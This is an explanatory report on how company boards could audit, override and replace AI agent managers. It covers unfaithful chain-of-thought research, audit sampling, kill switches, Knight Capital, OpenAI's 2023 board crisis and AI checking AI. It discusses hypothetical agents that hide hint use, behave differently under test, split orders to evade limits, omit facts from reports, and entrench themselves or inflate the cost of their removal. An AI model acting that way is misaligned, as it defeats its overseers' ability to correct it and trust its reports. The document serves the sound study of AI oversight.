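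Replay also lets the auditors test the agent's explanation. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factor that a model's reasoning presents as decisive and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The auditors could swap only the two delivery times. If speed was decisive, the agent should now usually choose Supplier A. If it still chooses B in 18 of 20 runs, another factor is determining the choice. By changing other details one at a time, the auditors might discover that the agent prefers any supplier whose stock it can check automatically.

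Replay shows how an agent tends to decide, but it doesn't quite prove why the agent placed a particular order in April. An agent might also behave differently if it recognises a test. The auditors need the old model too, and the supplier may have withdrawn it. The manufacturer's contract should therefore guarantee access to old versions for, say, two years. It should also guarantee access to the agent's full reasoning, which AI suppliers don't always show their customers.

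The records may be incomplete. *The Ungovernable Machine* cites findings by NIST, the US standards agency, that companies' logs are often split across systems and that thorough monitoring is expensive. It also describes companies switching off tamper-resistant logs to speed up their systems. If an agent can rewrite its own code, the log also has to record each change, or nobody will be able to reconstruct the version that made a given decision.

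### Do an agent's stated reasons match its real ones?

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a professor favours answer C. If the model then chooses C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

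In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, when hints had influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A board choosing an agent could ask its supplier how often the agent acknowledges such hints.

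Models often mention a hint in their reasoning but not in their answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. When the hint was unethical, such as a leaked answer key, the share with such words only in the reasoning rose to 62.7%.

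An agent's report to its board is more like a model's final answer than its reasoning. If these results carry over, auditors who read only the report would miss more than half of the decisions that something improper had influenced. They would miss far fewer if they also read the agent's reasoning.

The exact percentages may be inaccurate because Young searched for words such as "professor", "source" and "leaked", which can miss paraphrases and count coincidental matches. Neither of Young's studies tested the newest proprietary models, and answering a multiple-choice question is quite different from making a management decision such as choosing a supplier.

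That last difference may help auditors. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Otherwise it is often "performative", and the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. An agent that compares 60 suppliers on price, quality and delivery probably needs to write out the comparison, but it could favour a familiar name without any reasoning.

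*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but far from perfect. An auditor should therefore investigate anything suspicious in an agent's reasoning, but should not be reassured by finding nothing suspicious.

### How many decisions should auditors check?

Suppose a fraction p of an agent's decisions are bad, and auditors check n of them at random. The chance that they find at least one bad decision is:

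1 − (1 − p)^n

If one decision in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 300 will include a bad one only 26% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding one, the auditors need to check about 3,000.

| Decisions checked | 1 in 100 is bad | 1 in 1,000 is bad | 1 in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

A clean audit sample can still leave many bad decisions undetected. If auditors check 300 decisions and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are bad. But if the company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, almost 100 of those could still be bad.

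At half an hour each, 3,000 checks would take 1,500 hours, about six times the time a typical director spends on a company in a year. Employees could do the work, but replaying each decision would take much longer. An AI system could check every decision if the board had good reason to trust it.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every bad decision they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one in 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

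Copies of an agent tend to share their mistakes, so auditors who find that an agent misread a clause in one contract can search the log for similar errors in others.

### Sampling by stakes

Auditors can use their time better by checking more of the decisions that matter most. Consider a larger company whose agents make 10,000 purchases a quarter, worth $254 million in total. Its auditors have time to check 300. If they choose at random, every purchase has a 3% chance of a check, and they will on average examine 3% of the money. They could instead divide their time like this:

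| Size of purchase | Number | Average value | Number checked | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | $2 million | 100 | 100% |
| Medium | 900 | $50,000 | 150 | 17% |
| Small | 9,000 | $1,000 | 50 | 0.6% |

They would then examine about 82% of the money with the same amount of work. They should still check some small purchases, because the agents might otherwise learn that nobody looks at them. They should also pick the sample after the agents have made their decisions, using a method the agents can't see or predict.

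Price is a poor guide to some dangers, though. Suppose an agent pays a contractor $800 to update the company's payment software and accidentally gives the contractor the power to approve bank transfers. Because the purchase is small, the auditors have only a 0.6% chance of checking it, which is lower than if they had sampled purely at random.

The auditors could rank decisions by the most damage each could do. They would then check every decision that affects bank access, product safety or customer data, regardless of how much money it involved. This would catch the $800 mistake only if somebody had thought to include software updates among the decisions to check.

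Even an auditor who checks every dangerous decision may do so too late. The contractor could empty the company's account in an afternoon, while the auditors might not look at the purchase until the end of the quarter. If the company could not recover from a bad decision, someone has to check that decision before it takes effect, which is a reason to make it a reserved matter.

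## Could a board stop or replace an AI management in practice?

A board could stop its AI agents within seconds if it had already set up a way to do so. Keeping the company running afterwards would be much harder, and a board that can't do that may never be willing to stop the agents.

### Four override rights

An override right is the board's power to block, reverse or halt a management decision, or to remove the manager. Each of these four powers requires different preparation. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent is about to commit $3 million to a steel supplier that the directors distrust. They could block the deal, cancel it after the agent signs, pause the agent before it signs another, or replace the agent.

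| Override right | Technical needs | Contract needs | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block in advance | A bank or signing system that refuses deals above the limit | A ban on the agent's supplier changing the limit | Stop harm that no limit covers |
| Reverse afterwards | A full record of what the agent agreed | Cancellation clauses in the deals the agent signs | Recover leaked data, money sent to a thief or steel already made into brakes |
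| Pause | A switch outside the agents' control that stops every copy | The right to suspend the service without the supplier's consent | Hold back deadlines that pass in the meantime |
| Replace | Records and instructions that another manager can use | Return of data, help with the handover, a modest termination fee | Recover what the old agent knew but never recorded |

Whether the board can reverse an agent's decision depends mostly on the other parties involved. A steel company that signed a contract in good faith will expect to be paid, whatever the directors think of the agent. The manufacturer could insist on the right to cancel any large contract within ten days, but suppliers would probably charge for that. Some decisions cannot be reversed at all, such as selling brakes that later fail on the road, so the board should make those reserved matters.

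A pause works best if it cuts the agents' access to bank accounts, email and signing systems. An instruction to stop works only if the agents obey it, and they might doubt that it came from the board. The pause also has to cover any agents that the first ones created.

Trading firms already have to think about such contracts. In a February 2026 briefing (available from the Dutch regulator, the AFM), the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, advises firms to have the "unconditional capacity" to suspend or terminate an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. It also advises them to have access to the algorithm's records and test results. The briefing isn't binding and covers only investment firms, but a manufacturer could put the same terms in its contract.

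### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while its staff watched. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had later broken this code by accident, so it no longer registered when an order had been filled. When 212 customer orders set off the old code, the server kept trading after they were filled. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and another $3.15 billion that it had sold without owning.

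The staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. If the position had grown at a steady pace, it would have passed that limit in about a second. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the trading, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

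The technology team then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the old code to run on those servers too. Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

A group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a rival, Getco, according to Finextra. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

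Knight's router was far simpler than an agent manager, and the people watching it were specialists. Ten part-time directors would have done worse, because they would have needed most of the 45 minutes to convene a call. But few management decisions lose $10 million a minute. If the manufacturer's agent overpays for steel by $50,000 a day, a week's delay costs $350,000. Knight is a close precedent for agents that can trade, move money or change software, but a poor one for an agent negotiating a merger.

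### Why limits suit a slow board

The loss before anyone stops an agent is roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time people take to notice, decide and act. A board can't shorten that time much, but it can set a limit in advance that applies without the board having to act. For example, the manufacturer's directors might spend two hours in June deciding that the agent may commit at most $2 million a day. If the agent goes wrong at 3 a.m. in August, the payment system will block any contract that would take the day's total over that limit.

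American rules for brokers rely on limits of this kind. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have systems that reject orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds, and to keep those systems under their "direct and exclusive control". Knight was breaking this rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, suggests that firms should be able to disable an algorithm quickly and in few steps.

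The EU's rules go further. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm must:

- set limits on the price, value and number of an algorithm's orders before deploying it;
- switch the system off automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on;
- have alerts that go off within five seconds of a problem;
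- be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the rule calls "kill functionality".

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision should be enough to withdraw every order, though the firm doesn't need a single button for this. Exchanges must also be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its orders, under rules in the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. The manufacturer's bank could similarly agree to freeze payments when the board's chair called.

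A kill function cancels only unfilled orders. At Knight, it would have ended the trading but left the firm with the positions it had already taken.

Limits also fail when nobody foresaw the problem. Knight had a cap on order prices, but it didn't cover orders received before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Directors who hear that "all controls are working" should ask which possible failures no control covers.

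Even a well-chosen limit needs testing. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends checking that blocks trigger. It also describes firms that had set unreasonable thresholds for their business, or relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them. ESMA's briefing says traders shouldn't be able to get round a block by splitting a large order into smaller ones, as the manufacturer's agent did with its twenty steel contracts.

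An agent that overpays by 20% on every contract could stay within a $2 million daily limit for years. To stop it, the directors would have to act against a manager that had broken none of their limits, and then cope with the consequences.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, the company decided to rehire him. According to OpenAI's summary, a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" when they dismissed him.

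Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return, Good Morning America reported. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had reportedly helped to remove Altman, signed it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest, and the staff threatened to join them there. The dismissal had also derailed a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees sell some of their shares, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). A new board soon replaced the one that had dismissed Altman.

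WilmerHale found that the directors hadn't expected to destabilise the company, and that they had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. The hurry may have been unnecessary, since Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The new board commissioned WilmerHale's review and had an interest in defending Altman's return, but nobody disputes how quickly the decision was reversed.

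Whether or not OpenAI's directors were right about Altman, they had the legal power to remove him. They could not make the removal last, because most of their staff might have left if he had not returned.

### What would protect an AI management from its board?

An AI agent probably wouldn't have hundreds of colleagues ready to resign for it. A company with few human employees might have nobody to write the letter. But the company could depend on the agent in other ways.

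The agent's supplier is the closest equivalent to Microsoft. It might run the manufacturer's purchasing, accounts and customer service as one system and refuse to stop one part without the others. Unless the contract prohibits it, the supplier might also serve a rival using what the agent has learned about the manufacturer's costs.

**Customers** could leave too. A carmaker whose ordering system gets a price from the manufacturer's agents in two seconds may not wait two days for a human to reply.

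The company may also have lost the **human skills** it needs. The buyers it let go in the first year will have other jobs by the third, and those who stayed may have forgotten how to negotiate a steel contract. If the board then stopped the agents, the people who took over could not do the work.

The most serious of these problems is probably the lack of any fallback management, meaning people or systems that could run the company if the agent managers were stopped. Without it, the board would have to give in to almost anyone. Having it would let the board wait out a dispute with the supplier and still answer customers, though slowly.

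OpenAI's staff told the directors what they wanted. Directors would get no such warning about a company's dependence on software, so they might discover its extent only after switching the agents off. They might also struggle to keep their plans secret, because agents that handle the company's email could read about them. An agent whose training led it to avoid interruptions could make itself harder to replace, but a company can become just as dependent on an agent without that aim.

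### When is it worth stopping the agents?

Let S be the cost of stopping the agents, L the loss that stopping would avoid, and p the probability of that loss if the board does nothing. Doing nothing costs pL on average, so the board should stop the agents only if:

p > S/L

Suppose the loss, L, is $100 million. If stopping the agents costs $20 million, the board should stop them once the probability of the loss exceeds 20%. If the company lets go of so many staff and other suppliers that stopping costs $80 million, the threshold rises to 80%, even though the board's legal powers have not changed.

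Auditors can rarely offer that much certainty. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is bad, meaning that the agent will lose the company $100 million this year unless someone stops it. As in the earlier audit example, a bad agent fails the auditors' check 70% of the time and a good one 5% of the time. If the agent fails, the chance that it is bad rises to about 61%. A board with S at $20 million should stop it at once. A board with S at $80 million should not, even though the agent is probably bad. That board can end up with only nominal control, although the auditors did their job and the directors understood the result.

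A pause can help such a board. Suppose it could halt the agents for a few days, at a cost of $1 million, while the auditors checked again independently. If the agent failed the second check, the chance that it was bad would rise to about 96%, and the board should replace it. The second check would save about $7 million on average, far more than the pause costs. Boards should therefore be much quicker to pause an agent than to replace it, and could let a named employee order a pause between meetings.

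Delay makes stopping the agent less worthwhile. If the agent has already caused half the damage when the board meets, stopping it can prevent only the remaining $50 million in damage. In that case, the threshold is 40% for the first board, and the second board should never stop the agent because doing so would cost more than it could save.

The board also has to know S. If it asks management, the agents will be estimating the cost of their own removal. An estimate of $80 million, when the true figure is $20 million, could protect a bad agent better than any clause in its supplier's contract. Directors may also hesitate to replace an agent because they would be embarrassed to admit that they chose the wrong one.

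### What would fallback management cost?

In this example, cutting S from $80 million to $20 million is worth about $4 million a year. With one routine check a year and sensible use of second checks, a board would expect to lose about $9.3 million a year to bad management, pauses and stoppages if S is $80 million, and $5.3 million if S is $20 million. The manufacturer could spend up to the difference on three remedies, whose prices below are invented.

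**A second supplier** might cost $1 million a year. Its agent could handle 20% of purchases at all times, which would keep it familiar with the business and give the board prices to compare. Unlike a human team, it could take on the other 80% within a day if it had the records and permissions. But if both suppliers build their agents on the same model, a fault that stops one may well affect the other.

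**Rehearsed shutdowns** might cost $500,000. The EU trading rules require firms to test their emergency arrangements every year, including how they would shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market and deal with its open orders. The manufacturer could run a similar test by stopping its agents at one factory. A two-day stop would prove little at a factory with eight days' supply of steel, so the test should last longer than that supply. The agents shouldn't be given the date, because they could stock up beforehand. A rehearsal would also give the board an estimate of S that didn't come from management.

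Rehearsals have their own risks. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test. One of its trading desks kept using the test data on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

**Retained staff** might cost $1.5 million for ten experienced buyers. They would need to handle some of the contracts, perhaps a tenth, to keep their skills. Ten buyers couldn't match agents that sign 900 contracts a quarter, but they could buy the steel that keeps the factories open and postpone less urgent purchases, such as office furniture. An AIC's owner would need people like them during the 30 days that the Delaware draft bill allows for naming a new agent.

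The three remedies together would cost $3 million a year. If they cut S to $20 million, they are worth the money, but not by a wide margin, and one rehearsal as bad as Knight's would cancel several years of the benefit. A company whose agents could do less damage might reasonably buy only one of the remedies.

Fallback management would also be an obvious target for savings. An agent instructed to cut costs by 5% could propose dismissing the ten buyers and dropping the second supplier, and in any year without a crisis the figures would support it. The directors should keep that decision for themselves, since approving the cuts could quadruple the cost of stopping the agent.

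## Would an AI adviser of its own help a board challenge management?

If an agent proposes to dismiss the ten experienced buyers, it will probably also write the paper that the directors read before they vote. The directors could give that paper to a board-side AI adviser, which works for the board, separately from management, to analyse and challenge what management says. Boards have begun to use AI, but few seem to have an adviser that is separate from management.

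### What boards use AI for

*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes an executive at IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year. She finds that AI is mostly used to summarise board papers and tidy up minutes. Even this can change how directors prepare, and she knows one who has started asking questions they would never have asked before.

Some directors and executives use AI to prepare for an argument. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks AI to argue against every deal so that no one at the meeting has to. A chief executive has AI play an activist investor, a shareholder who campaigns for changes. Other executives rehearse difficult board meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues.

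Rehearsals could help management more than the board. An executive who practises on a copy of a sceptical director learns which objections to prepare for, and may then find the real director easier to satisfy. An AI asked to attack every deal will find something to say against good deals as well as bad ones. Its objections are useful mainly when directors can check them, for example by phoning the customer whose orders the deal depends on.

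INSEAD Knowledge suggests having all directors try the same AI model for a few meetings and then compare notes. This makes training easier, but directors who prepare with the same model may arrive with the same questions. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors, told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink.

In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make. Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, so it benefits if boards think their rivals are moving quickly. The figure shows only that boards are discussing the question.

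*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes more ambitious uses proposed by Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD. An AI could work out alternatives when management offers only one option, as managers did in 99% of the decisions in the Israeli minutes. It could also listen to the meeting and tell the chair when one director has talked for too long or everyone has ignored a good point.

An AI that listens may leave a record, and a consultant at Board Intelligence warned Stern that investors might use such records in lawsuits against directors. If an AI adviser had warned the manufacturer's board about a contract and the directors had done nothing, its log could help prove that they consciously ignored a red flag. Some boards might therefore prefer to have no adviser, although the log would also make the adviser's warnings harder to ignore.

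### Lloyds and Samruk-Kazyna

In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, to acknowledge that it uses an AI agent in its board's work. Board Intelligence built the agent, which can read confidential papers, according to Tom Quinn's *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*. Its tasks include reducing errors in the board's decisions and strengthening oversight of risk. Lloyds's corporate governance director described its use more modestly, telling Retail Banker International that the bank was "trialling AI tools" to prepare better for discussions.

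At Lloyds, both executives and directors use the agent. Sharing it makes sense for summaries, but a shared system is not really the board's own adviser. If the manufacturer's directors typed their doubts about a steel contract into a system that management also used, management might learn what the directors planned to ask, unless the system kept the two groups' conversations separate.

Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna went further and gave its AI, SKAI, a vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI was elected to the board on 26 September 2025, a few days before the fund announced it, and took part in six of the seven board meetings held in the rest of that year. The fund's chief executive said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, but that doesn't show how it voted.

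Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, Birchall reports. Under Kazakh law only a natural person may be a director, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, which warns that someone could challenge the board's decisions. SKAI has stayed on the board. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a 2026 draft document for a share listing by the national railway company, calls it an additional member "on a pilot basis", alongside six humans.

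The board decides by simple majority. If all seven members vote, SKAI's vote decides the result only when the humans split three to three, and a challenge to its vote would do the most damage then. A non-voting AI could raise the same objections without this risk. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* describes one, Aiden Insight, which the Abu Dhabi company IHC appointed as a board observer in 2024.

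SKAI's independence is also unclear. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), it analyses the board's decisions since 2008 and runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* reports that the fund is building a company-wide AI system, also called SKAI. A link to that system could give the AI director more information than the other directors have. But if management builds and maintains the system, it could also influence the information the AI director receives.

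Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that in November 2026 the authorities detained the chief executive who had introduced SKAI, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. This is weak evidence against SKAI, because the allegation is unproven and the matter may never have come before the board.

### Six human boards and one AI board

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment, led by Shekshnia and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School, on how well AI could do a board's job. Seven boards each held a two-hour meeting to discuss the same business case with the same agenda. Six were made up of human executives and the seventh of AI chatbots, which followed standard board procedure and talked to one another without human help.

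Independent human experts and AI assessors then judged each board under eight headings:

- the quality of its decisions
- how practical they were
- how much the members learned together
- how fully they took part
- their use of facts
- whether the process was fair and inclusive
- how deeply they explored the issues
- how well the chair performed

The AI board did better in almost every respect. The assessors found that the human boards "hesitated and circled around options" and made little use of the papers they had received beforehand. The AI board cited figures from those papers, resolved discrepancies between them and turned its decisions into concrete next steps. It did worse on the informal and personal side of board work, such as building trust.

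A single AI board is a very small sample. If it and the six human boards were equally good, it would still have a one-in-seven chance of ranking first. The eight headings add less evidence than they seem to, because they all describe the same meeting. The assessors' comments suggest a wide gap, but a different set of chatbots might have done much worse.

The assessors judged how the boards reached their decisions, and nobody could observe whether those decisions would have worked. AI assessors may prefer discussions that resemble their own writing, although the human experts reached similar conclusions.

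The larger problem for a board that wants to challenge management is that the researchers supplied the documents, so no manager had chosen them to make a proposal look good. An AI that uses its papers well should help against a careless manager, but it could also analyse misleading figures thoroughly without noticing that they mislead. The experiment also compared AI boards with human ones, while the manufacturer would want to know whether human directors do better with an AI adviser. Shekshnia and Yakubovich don't expect AI boards to replace human ones, and recommend using AI boards to simulate discussions and test options.

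One article cites a poll in which 94% of 500 chief executives thought AI could give better counsel than at least one of their directors. If chief executives take their problems to AI instead of to directors, boards may hear about fewer of those problems.

### Why might a chief executive with AI tell the board less?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, by the economists Daniel Ferreira and Jin Li, turns this worry into a model. Like Adams and Ferreira's earlier model, it has a chief executive who may withhold information from a strict board. In the August 2026 version, it works like this:

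1. The chief executive works to find a deal and then assesses it. Nobody knows in advance how difficult the deal is or how able she is. Without AI, she has a 50% chance of getting the assessment right.
2. She checks her answer. If it is wrong, she can ask the board for help, and the deal then succeeds with probability 1 − η. The cost of help, η (eta), arises because directors who help her neglect their other duties.
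3. A chief executive who got the answer right has no reason to ask. A request therefore tells the board that she failed, and that a replacement would probably be better.
4. The board is tough with probability π (pi), and a tough board replaces her if she asks. Otherwise she keeps her job. Shareholders set π when they decide how independent the board should be.

She earns a bonus w if the deal succeeds, and keeping her job is worth B to her. She asks for help only if:

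(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ B

This is the same as π ≤ (1 − η)w/B. If shareholders make the board tougher than that, the chief executive hides her difficulties, the deal fails and the board doesn't learn that she is weak. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendlier board that sometimes keeps a chief executive it ought to replace.

AI enters the model in two ways. As an aid to skill, it multiplies the chief executive's own ability by α (alpha), which has nothing to do with the α in Aghion and Tirole's model. As an independent problem-solver, it can solve a problem that has defeated her with probability κ (kappa). She can consult it in private, so doing so doesn't put her job at risk. She now asks the board only if:

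(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B

The highest workable π falls to (1 − η − κ)w/B. The bonus must be just large enough to make looking for deals worth the effort cost c, so it changes to 2cα/(2α − 1 + κ).

The table uses Ferreira and Li's example figures for the model (η = 0.4, B = 0.048 and c = 0.02, where a successful deal is worth 1). The last row adds an invented improvement in the directors' skills.

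| What AI can do | Deal succeeds with the board's help | Bonus (w) | Chance of a tough board (π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 0.040 | 50% |
| Improve the chief executive's skill (α = 1.5) | 60% | 0.030 | 38% |
| Solve problems independently (κ = 0.2) | 60% | 0.033 | 28% |
| Both | 60% | 0.027 | 23% |
| Both, and help the directors | 80% | 0.027 | 34% |

An AI that solves problems independently weakens the board directly, by giving the chief executive another source of help. An AI that makes her more skilled weakens the board through her pay. Because she succeeds more often, a smaller bonus is enough to make her look for deals, but it also gives her less reason to risk her job by asking the board for help.

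An AI that improves skills raises the company's value, even though the board monitors less, but one that solves problems independently lowers it. With the second kind, the company keeps more weak chief executives, and this loses it more than it saves on the chief executive's bonus. In the model, the loss arises simply because the chief executive could use the AI's solution. She never does, because the friendlier board leads her to keep taking her problems to the directors.

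### Does it help if the directors have AI too?

Giving the board its own AI adviser helps somewhat. When directors can give better help, the chief executive has more reason to ask for it, so shareholders can choose a tougher board. In the last row of the table, AI raises the success rate of the board's help by 20 percentage points, the same amount as κ. The chance of a tough board then rises from 23% to 34%, still below the original 50%.

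Ferreira and Li find that AI can reverse the decline in monitoring only if it improves the directors' help sufficiently more than it improves the chief executive's alternatives. If her AI solves just 5% of the problems that defeat her and doesn't improve her skill, the success rate of the board's help would have to rise 8 points, from 60% to 68%, to bring the chance of a tough board back to 50%. A 5-point rise would cancel the attraction of the AI, but not the effect of her smaller bonus. Ferreira and Li also suspect that AI will tend to help chief executives more, because the directors in the model start out more capable and have less to gain.

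A board could instead use AI to find things out for itself. Suppose its AI has some chance of discovering that the chief executive has a deal she can't assess. In the model, this makes no difference, because the company has already made the board friendly enough for her to report such problems. The risk of being found out therefore doesn't lead her to report more, and the AI discovers nothing that she wouldn't have told the directors.

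The result would change if the board could prove that the chief executive had withheld information and could penalise her for it under her contract. Ferreira and Li rule this out because they think the problems a chief executive faces are too complex to describe in a contract beforehand.

### Which steps still hold if the manager is an AI agent?

The model assumes that the chief executive is human and has a career to protect. Ferreira and Li describe her job as a "messy" bundle of tasks that only a human can do. They relax this a little by letting AI find deals on its own. Once it does so well enough, the company stops paying her to look, and both her bonus and the board's monitoring fall to their minimum, but she keeps her job. If the manager is an AI agent, each step of the argument needs to be re-examined.

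**Fear of dismissal** may disappear. By default, an agent has no salary or reputation to lose, so B could be zero, and then even a very tough board wouldn't discourage it from asking for help. But an agent doesn't earn a bonus either. If w is also zero, the agent has no reason to ask in the model, and the slightest preference for staying in place would stop it from asking. Whether it reports its difficulties would depend on its training and instructions. An agent that acts as though it cares about the deal's success has a reason to ask, provided the directors can help.

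That last condition becomes harder to meet, because **AI as a substitute for the board's advice** does not depend on careers, so it still applies when an AI replaces the human manager and probably gets stronger. Ferreira and Li assume that the board gives better help than AI does (1 − η is greater than κ). On a question such as whether a steel price is fair, a good AI model may already be better than ten part-time directors. Once κ reaches 1 − η, the manager gains nothing by asking the board, however friendly it is. The agent would still need the directors for questions of preference, such as how much risk to take, but it would stop bringing them technical problems, and the board would lose the information that came with those problems.

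A friendlier board is therefore the wrong response for most agents. As in Adams and Ferreira's model, such a board gets more information only if the manager values its position. Otherwise the company gives up some of its power to replace bad managers and gets no information in return. Even if an agent does act to protect its position, retraining or replacing it would usually be safer than promising to keep it.

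The board could instead require the agent to report certain events and check that it does. Ferreira and Li rule out contracts that punish withholding, but an agent's records make such contracts more practical. For instance, a log might show that the agent learned on 3 April that a supplier was close to bankruptcy and left this out of its June summary. The directors wouldn't have to foresee that problem, because a general rule to report threats to the steel supply would be enough to show that the agent had broken its instructions.

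Finding problems independently could become the main benefit of a board's AI adviser, though it made no difference with a human chief executive. Suppose the directors should hear about ten problems in a quarter. The human chief executive in the model reports all ten, so an adviser has none left to find. If an AI agent running the company reports only four and the adviser finds half of the other six, the board would hear about seven.

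To find omissions, the adviser would need the agents' logs, bank data and suppliers' original offers as well as the board papers. From the papers alone, it could notice that the figures don't add up or that there is only one option, but not that the agent had left out a cheaper supplier. Like the board's own auditors, the adviser should answer only to the board, and management shouldn't be able to read the directors' questions to it. Even then, it might miss some of the same things the manager misses.

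With that access, the adviser could properly examine the proposal to dismiss the ten buyers. It could look up which contracts they handled during the last rehearsed shutdown and estimate how many days the factories would have run without the buyers. The directors could then compare its answer with the agent's before voting.

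## Can one AI be trusted to check another on a board's behalf?

The directors can't review all 300 contracts a purchasing agent signs, and they couldn't follow an AI adviser's analysis of all 300 either. Checking a decision is often easier than making it, so a second AI could read every contract and show the directors only those that look wrong. This works only if the second AI can recognise a bad contract and doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent that signed it.

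### When is checking easier than deciding?

Checking is easiest when there is a clear test. Preparing the manufacturer's accounts takes thousands of judgements about what each payment was for, but a checker can see at once whether they balance. A checker can also confirm in seconds that a signed contract contains a cap on price rises, even though the cap may have taken weeks to negotiate.

AI models also tend to check better than they solve. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models attempted hard, open-ended maths problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. All three judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct ones. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so these models were finding some of their own mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks and found that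 checking improved results most in maths and logic.

Strategy is much harder to check. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares the problem to darts. A bigger dartboard is easier to hit, but a checker has to know exactly where the edge is. Many five-year plans could work for the manufacturer, and the agent needs to find only one, but the checker has to judge whether that particular plan is good enough. Nobody will know whether it judged correctly until about 2031, and they may never find out if the directors drop the plan on its advice.

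*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) argues that, unlike programming, fields without an independent test can't divide the work into proposing and checking. A checker could still catch careless errors, such as a sales forecast that contradicts the factory's budget, but it might not catch an unwise plan.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

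An AI judge is likely to mark a mistake as correct if it would make the same mistake itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a more capable model from another family 67%.

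Later work suggests that using models from different companies does little to guarantee that they make different mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. Two copies of the same model both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed, though the second agent may sometimes have inherited the first one's mistake. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not clearly reduce it further.

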